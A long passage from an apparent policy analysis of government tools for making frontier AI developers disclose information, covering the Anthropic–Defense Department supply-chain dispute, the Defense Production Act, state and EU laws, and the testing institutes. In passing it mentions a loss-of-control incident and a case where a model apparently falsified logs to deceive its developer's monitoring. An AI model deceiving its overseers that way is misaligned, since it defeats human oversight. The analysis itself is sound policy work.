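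The possible loss from exclusion is much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company asking a court for protection has reason to estimate high, although the government offered no evidence against the figure. Suppose the loss is $2 billion, the lowest amount the phrase could reasonably mean. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance of exclusion, p × L is $200 million. Adding the whole award, also $200 million, the company should accept any disclosure that costs it less than $400 million. At 50 per cent, the limit rises to $1.2 billion.

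These probabilities are invented. The calculations also treat revenue as profit, so the real limits are lower. Refusing can also bring in customers, which reduces L. After the department announced that it would blacklist Anthropic, consumers drove "unprecedented demand" for its chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Some founders and employees will refuse certain work at almost any price.

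### Google's withdrawal and return

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Department of Defense programme that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. Some employees resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, and the engineers who objected could easily find work elsewhere. The department turned to other suppliers.

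Google has since returned to military work. It removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025 and took one of the four defence awards that July. In April 2026 it agreed to supply classified networks, although hundreds of employees had urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. By then some of its staff had supported Anthropic in court. Bloomberg Government reported that dozens of researchers from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had written that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably" handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

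Employees had less influence over Google in 2026 than in 2018, perhaps because management now wanted the work and several competitors were ready to take it. In both years, employees objected mainly to what the military might do with AI. It is much less clear that they would resign over a requirement to send officials a summary of test results.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

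In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the official who led the talks. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

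Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

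### The designations

A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contract work. The US government has typically reserved it for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that would have reached far beyond defence work. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him that power. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after Trump's order.

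Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March under two laws. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days before that email, he had described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat to national security.

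Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws must be filed in different courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

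### Why two laws gave two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table draws on Lin's order and the National Law Review's account of the appeal ruling.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
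| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
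| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Notice and a chance to reply afterwards were enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The results differ largely because of how the judges read the words "subvert" and "manipulate". Lin read Section 3252 as a law against hidden sabotage by hostile parties, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive. He wrote that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But he held that a company manipulates a product under Section 4713 if it deliberately trains the product to refuse certain tasks, a reading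 that makes the company's motive irrelevant.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motives, which the wording does not explain. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and on Michael's friendly email of 4 March, which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the fact that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and excluded it only after it refused the new term.

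The judges also understood the limits differently. Lin found that on the version of Claude made for national security users, the department's usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy technically, see the military's prompts, or change a model once the department had installed it. In its briefs, the government cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. He thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

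This part of the dispute was about disclosure, because the department could not see what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. A contract that required Anthropic to describe any trained-in refusals and let officials test for them might have eased that worry. It would not have settled the disagreement, since the department objected to the limits themselves. Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers already tested each new Claude model before using it.

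### The dissent, and events since September

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so judges should read it as covering similar conduct, meaning subversion or deception. If the phrase covers every deliberate design choice, the words about malice add almost nothing. She warned that the majority's reading would force a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

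The National Law Review's lawyers shared some of that concern. They pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a company could count as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off a software service when a customer fails to pay. No court has approved a designation on such facts, and the department would still have to find the designation necessary for national security and show that it had no reasonable milder option. But the D.C. Circuit was lenient on that second requirement, accepting that the department preferred a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude.

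On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse based this prediction on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

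The Section 4713 designation remains in force, but a permanent injunction blocks the one under Section 3252, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Defence contractors therefore still cannot use Claude in their work for the department, even though Anthropic won in California. Lin's ruling there also struck down the orders under which several civilian agencies had stopped using Anthropic's products at the president's direction.

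The financial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Both could be true, because investors may expect Anthropic's commercial sales to grow much faster than its defence business shrinks. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might not survive the same treatment.

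### Who may limit a lawful use

The department holds that a supplier may not limit what the military lawfully does. Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what is lawful, and voters did not choose Amodei. There is also a practical argument that a commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know it will work, and the model keeps changing. At the appeal hearing, Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If he is right, testing the current version can't assure a commander that the next one will work.

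Anthropic holds that a seller may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this, partly because an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to it.

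Both sides accept that a company may refuse and that the government may then buy from someone else. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department is free to choose another vendor. They disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. A designation goes further than an ordinary customer's decision to stop buying, because it also makes other companies stop using the product in their defence work.

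The department's case is strongest for systems that might fail in combat because of a hidden restriction. It is weaker for a contractor that uses Claude to check routine software, where a refusal would cause little more than a delay. A system-by-system review could have distinguished between these uses, but the D.C. Circuit did not require one.

### Whether threats would produce disclosure

The Anthropic dispute shows that the US government will try to exclude a leading American developer over a contract term, and that a court may let it. It does not show how a developer would respond to a demand for information, because Anthropic was not refusing to inform the government. Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute, even though offices of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, removed Claude from their systems in March. In April, while suing the government,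 Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access.

Those briefings are fairly close to Part 2 of the sample promise. Anthropic gave them without a new contract and despite the designation, so it probably considered the cost of that disclosure low. It may also have wanted to look cooperative while its case was in court. We can't tell from the briefings whether the company would accept a binding duty, give notice of its training runs, or let officials pass its results to a rival state. Passing them on would raise C considerably, and developers that readily brief the US government might refuse to allow it.

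The government also probably could not lawfully use a designation to punish silence. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on what Anthropic did to Claude's function, and a developer that won't say when its next training run starts has not changed the function of any product the department uses. Officials could argue that a secretive supplier might be hiding something in its models, and the majority's reading of the law leaves some room for that argument. Declining to buy from the developer would be legally safer, but the developer would then lose only V, which is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size.

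The threat could even reduce what companies tell the government. Amodei's emails explained where Claude was unreliable, including its "edge cases, and failure modes". This useful safety information came out because the company was explaining a refusal. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reported that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A developer that has watched this case may decide to accept the military's terms and say less about its model's weaknesses. The government would then be promising State B transparency when its own suppliers had become less open.

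So far, though, the threat has not clearly driven frontier developers out of government work. Anthropic went to court to keep its access to the defence market, and the department had signed up eight other companies for its classified networks by 1 May. These agreements are only weak evidence that firms give way under pressure, because xAI had reached its agreement before the designation and the others had commercial reasons to sign. A developer that earns nearly all its money from businesses and consumers might still decide that defence work is not worth the risk of a public fight.

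Competition between suppliers helps the government much more in a dispute over how a model may be used than in one over what a developer must disclose. If Anthropic won't allow Claude to choose targets, the department can ask OpenAI or Google for a model that will. Hegseth had this advantage in February, and OpenAI's deal the same day confirmed it. But OpenAI cannot tell the government when Anthropic will start its next training run. Part 1 of the sample promise covers every developer, so a government that excludes one for refusing to disclose punishes it without getting the information and loses any briefings the contract provided.

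A developer that knows this can hold out, especially if it has many private customers, as Anthropic does, or if its model is clearly better than the alternatives. The NSA reportedly used Mythos after the blacklisting, which suggests that the department found it harder to do without Anthropic than Hegseth's remark about other vendors had implied.

A developer also loses more by disclosing when its competitors don't have to. If only one developer has to reveal its training schedule, its rivals may learn something valuable from a leak while revealing nothing themselves. Each developer gives up much less of its lead if all of them accept the same duty on the same day. A government would therefore do better to offer every frontier developer the same disclosure term than to bargain with them separately, though the offer would still fail if one company refused.

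## Contracts compared with legal powers to compel access

A developer can turn down a contract but can't lawfully ignore a statute or an order made under one, so a legal power to compel access can be used on developers that refuse a contract. The United States briefly used such a power to ask for most of what Parts 1 and 2 of the sample promise require.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and presidents have mostly used it to have defence and emergency orders filled first. Under the U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may also demand reports and records from "any person", inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. If someone defies a subpoena, a court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt. A wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by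 a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer's executives would take the prison term more seriously than the fine, which is negligible for such a company.

The president can demand information only if it is needed to administer or enforce the Act. Since 2003, these purposes have included studying whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must also define an inquiry's purpose beforehand and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A demand made only to satisfy State B might fail these tests.

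President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

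Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, and clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could carry out a very large run before any of them started one. The reporting list did not include loss-of-control incidents, the subject of Part 3.

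In late January, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the reports were about to begin. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. A company with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to the summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A developer hiding a run would therefore have had to make a false statement to the government, which is riskier than saying nothing.

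The department had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The information power remained in the statute, and a later president could use it again.

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's model on its own terms. A senior official said the department would compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*). Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026)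 that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side.

No court had to decide, because the department used the supply-chain risk designations instead. Officials had doubted whether they could trust Anthropic at all, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*. A demand for test results would probably be easier to defend than one for a redesigned model, because the Act explicitly mentions reports and records.

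The threat may have made the Act harder to renew. Senator Warren warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years but let the president prioritise contracts only in declared emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) does not connect the bill with Anthropic, and the limits it describes would not apply to the information power.

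### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information without an official having to request it. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and is strictest for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which the federal access process does not cover.

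Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, five times the limit in Part 3. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer's monitoring can also count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case might meet that test.

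New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened. If Washington had promised State B a report within the same 72 hours, Washington could receive the developer's report just as its own was due. Illinois has taken up a similar approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described bills in Illinois and New York that would combine published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. An audit would let State B rely on someone other than the developer, though the developer might still choose the auditor.

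These reports go to state officials, but the federal government would make the promises to State B. California's officials may forward incident reports to the federal government but don't have to. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so his administration might be reluctant to rely on those laws.

### European and Chinese powers

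The EU AI Act comes closest to Part 1. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations, so notice may be due before training ends. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's reported annualised figure in July, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion.

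The EU AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. It excludes AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and much of the research done before a model reaches the market. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own staff might therefore not have to report it.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and its broad wording affects how far other states trust Chinese companies. Companies make routine disclosures under the 2023 rules on generative AI. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, a company must assess its security and file details of its algorithm. Regulators can also ask where its training data came from and how its staff labelled the data. They mainly want to know whether the model will produce forbidden content, and the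 rules exempt models that the company does not offer to the public in China. The government can probably compel companies to disclose much more than these filings contain, but its published rules do not require them to notify it of a training run.

The table compares a contract with three of these statutes.

| | Contract | Defense Production Act, information power | California's frontier law | EU AI Act |
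|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The company that signed | Any person who receives a demand | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| What they must tell | Whatever the two sides wrote in | Whatever the president needs to administer the Act or study the industrial base | Safety plans, release reports, internal-use risks and critical incidents | Technical documents, notice of large models, serious incidents and answers to requests |
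| Penalty | Lost payment, termination or damages | $10,000, a year in prison or both; contempt of court | Up to $1 million per violation, for the larger developers | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, by not signing | Not lawfully, but they can challenge the demand in court | Not lawfully | Only by staying out of the EU market |
| Is the duty public? | Often not | The statute is, but a particular demand may not be | Yes, and so is much of the information | Yes, but most of the answers are confidential |
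| Does the law allow onward sharing? | Only if the contract and other laws permit it | Yes, if the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence | To the federal government; it does not mention foreign ones | To foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement |

California's published reports largely avoid the problem of onward sharing, because State B can read them online. But a developer may redact trade secrets and national security information, which are likely to interest State B most.

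### Promises of effort and promises of result

If State A signs a treaty containing the sample promise and a developer refuses to hand over its test results, State A cannot excuse its failure by saying that domestic law gave it no power to compel the developer. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using their domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. China is a party to the convention, and the United States, though not a party, accepts many of its rules as customary law.

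International lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which a state breaks if the promised thing does not happen, from obligations of conduct, which it breaks if it does not try hard enough. A state that depends on contracts should promise only effort. Part 3 of the sample promise could be read as either kind of obligation.

A promise of result would read: "State A will notify State B of every serious loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI developer in its territory within 72 hours of the developer discovering it."

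A promise of effort could read, "State A will use all means reasonably available to it to learn of such incidents, and will notify State B within 72 hours of learning of one."

The second half of the effort version still commits State A to a result, but one that requires only its own officials to act. If the Medicare breach had fallen under the first version, State A would have broken its promise by mid-August, even if OpenAI had told it nothing. Under the effort version, the 72 hours would have started only when State A's government heard of the breach.

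State B would then ask what means State A had and whether it had used them. A government with an information power that it never uses could find these questions awkward. The United States could hardly claim to have tried everything reasonable if it had only asked developers for information and had not used the Defense Production Act. State A could instead promise only to use its contracts, but State B would get much less from that.

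In 2011 an international tribunal, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, advised that a state sponsoring a deep-seabed mining company could not use a contract with the company in place of laws and regulations. The chamber held this even though the state's main duty is to make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules. It reasoned partly that other states might be unable to see what a private contract required. The law of the sea specifically calls for sponsoring states to have laws and regulations, so the opinion doesn't bind states that make promises about AI. But State B could reasonably object that it can't see what an unpublished defence contract requires.

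If the sample promise is only political, Article 27 does not apply, and breaking it has diplomatic rather than legal consequences. State B would probably be just as displeased if the reason was a company's refusal.

### Agreements tied to foreign investment

Some companies sign binding disclosure agreements because the government controls something they need. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a national security agreement with the companies. The president can block the deal, or undo it if the companies completed it without clearance.

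These agreements often include the tools that the AI contracts lack. A company may have to appoint a government-approved security officer, pay for an outside monitor and regular audits, admit inspectors, and report incidents by a fixed deadline. Since December 2024, CFIUS has been able to fine a company for a breach by up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

T-Mobile US, which the German company Deutsche Telekom controls, signed such an agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint. In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined the company $60 million, its largest penalty at that time. The fine was both for failing to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and for reporting some of the incidents late. It was only about 0.2 per cent of the merger's announced value of $26 billion.

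T-Mobile signed because it had so much to gain. *V*, the company's gain from accepting, was the benefit of a $26 billion merger, which needed approval that no other customer could give. For Anthropic's defence award, *V* was at most $100 million a year.

Funds from Gulf states have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But a developer that raises all its money at home doesn't need CFIUS approval, and CFIUS usually has no jurisdiction over a small foreign stake that gives the investor no board seat, no say in the business and no access to private technical information. Any conditions CFIUS imposes must also address a risk that the deal creates. It could require a developer to keep a foreign investor away from its model weights, but a requirement to give notice of every training run would be much harder to justify.

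The law also restricts how the information can be shared. CFIUS may share it with allied or partner governments for national security purposes, under confidentiality rules, but not with a rival such as State B.

A government could also make disclosure a condition of other things that developers need, such as export licences or federal land for data centres. It would need legal authority for each condition, and companies would argue that the conditions amount to regulation.

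### The case for contracts

A government can sign a contract without waiting for its legislature. The Department of Defense announced deals with eight companies on 1 May 2026, while the Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose its reporting rule. But contracts aren't always faster. A government can compel disclosure quickly if the statute already exists, as the 90-day deadline for the first reports showed. GSA took about seven months to turn its March draft into a contract clause that agencies could use, and it dropped much of the disclosure from the final version.

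Contracts can also provide explanations from a developer's engineers, which are harder to get through legal powers. A customer can ask for a specific test on a specific version of a model and arrange for the engineers to explain the results. A regulator can ask equally narrow questions, and the European Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. A subpoena can force an engineer to testify, but with a lawyer present the engineer will probably volunteer very little.

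The best argument for contracts is probably that they preserve voluntary cooperation. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos while it was suing the government, and developers let CAISI test models with reduced safeguards. A company that feels threatened might stop offering this kind of help and send only what the law requires. But compulsory reporting need not end voluntary cooperation. A developer that has to file a short incident report can still invite officials to study the logs, and if the relationship breaks down, the government still gets the report.

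### The case for compulsion

A statute can cover every developer in a country, as Part 1 requires, and no set of contracts has done so. In practice, a statute's coverage is never complete, because a developer can stay just below a computing threshold or train in another country. California's revenue test also exempts a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell from the strictest duties, even though it could train a very capable model. Lawmakers can lower a threshold that turns out to be too high, while an official relying on contracts has to persuade the missing company to sign one.

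Legal powers can also require the same disclosure from every developer, which matters because developers fear disclosing more than their competitors do. Voluntary practice has not removed that problem, and Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Commentators at Lawfare, quoted in The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails*, objected that "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a chief executive was setting the terms for military AI, when Congress should set them. The strongest objection to uniform rules is that they burden small developers more. A company with a hundred lawyers can comply more easily than one with two, and may welcome a rule that slows its smaller rival.

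Most of the Defense Production Act, including its information power, expires unless Congress renews it, which weakens the argument that legal powers are more permanent than contracts. The authority has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the law behind CFIUS reviews is one of the few parts with no expiry date.

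The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The information power is written to last two years longer than the rest of the Act, so a lapse in December might not end it at once, though officials would have less of the Act left to administer.

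A defender of compulsion can answer that the Act is an unusually fragile example, because it allows presidents to request information but does not require them to. Trump ended Biden's reporting scheme without amending the statute. California and the EU wrote the duty to report into law, so a new governor or commissioner cannot cancel it by signing an order.

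## Whether these arrangements survive a change of government

State A may have to keep its promise after the officials who made it have left office. Of the main American arrangements, only the testing agreements have been through a change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, under President Biden, while the four defence awards, the access process and GSA's purchasing clause date from President Trump's second term.

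### The testing agreements since 2024

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, as part of its work under Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the reporting duty imposed under the Defense Production Act, but the institute continued because NIST could run it under its existing powers. Its memoranda with the companies also continued because they did not depend on the order.

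In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new mission put more weight on American competitiveness and foreign threats, but it still included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for national security risks. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to fit the secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

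The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not require anyone to alter existing contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

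The basic exchange survived the change of government. In August 2024, NIST announced access to major new models before and after their release, and it described much the same arrangement in May 2026. The TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute set up two months before Biden left office, was still giving feedback on tests.

The institute's purpose changed more than its access did. In 2024 it aimed to study safety risks and ways to reduce them. Its current mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If State B is one of those adversaries, it would be relying on test results from an office that also investigates State B's models.

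Outsiders can't compare the old terms with the new ones because neither administration published them. For example, only one of the 2024 and 2026 texts might require Anthropic to give the institute a summary of its own tests. Outsiders also don't know whether the agreements have an end date, how much notice a company must give before leaving, or whether either version lets officials share findings with another government.

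### Three directors in about a year

Some of the worst disruption came in the middle of Trump's term. In April 2026 the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The White House had realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

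His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported an official's statement that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI since then, and AP reported in November that it still had no permanent head.

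Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI still signed agreements within weeks of Burns's removal. But many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a developer, so the government has fewer good candidates if people can lose the job for having worked at the wrong company. Developers may also be more guarded with officials they expect to leave within months.

The institute's published work changed too. AP's report that it had stopped publishing research needs some qualification, because the institute helped write the October practices on AI incidents and on 24 November asked for comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model.) The institute does seem to have stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform. In late November the latest assessment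 on its own page was of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Public reports are the easiest kind of information to give State B, and these seem to have stopped without a change of president to warn it.

### Bills to make the institute permanent

In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills that would have written the institute into law, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was still calling in July 2026 for CAISI to become a permanent unit of NIST. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, covers developers' internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

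A law would stop a commerce secretary from closing the institute by memo. It would protect the agreements less unless it also required developers to take part. It could not guarantee good leadership, since a president who dislikes an office can leave it without a director.

### The British renaming

UK AISI has already survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The government signed its memorandum with Anthropic at the same time, so the change of name did not deter the company.

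Both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, and both kept testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Part 2 of the sample promise depends on these tests. The tests have probably lasted because governments with very different politics want the results. NIST lists joint work under the names the two institutes adopted in 2025, so their collaboration has also continued.

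The British arrangement is not much firmer in law. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. All three of its memoranda date from after the 2024 election, so none has been through a change of government. The main difference is that UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, so a minister could still close it but would have more to dismantle.

### Why these arrangements are easy to end

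The US government can end even a binding contract early, without any breach by the contractor, under a right called termination for convenience. This right grew out of wartime buying, when the government needed a way to stop weapons orders once the fighting was over. Under the standard clauses, the government pays the contractor for the work it has done, a reasonable profit on that work, and some of the cost of winding down, but not the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract.

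Suppose a developer signs a four-year, $100 million contract that includes a duty to report training runs. After one year and $25 million of work, a new administration ends the contract. The government owes winding-down costs but nothing for the remaining $75 million of work, and the duty to report normally ends too. The termination clause that allows this protects taxpayers from paying for things the government no longer needs, but it also lets a new defence secretary end a disclosure that a foreign state was counting on. Parties to other transaction agreements negotiate their own termination rules, so a department could in principle give up this right, though its lawyers would be reluctant.

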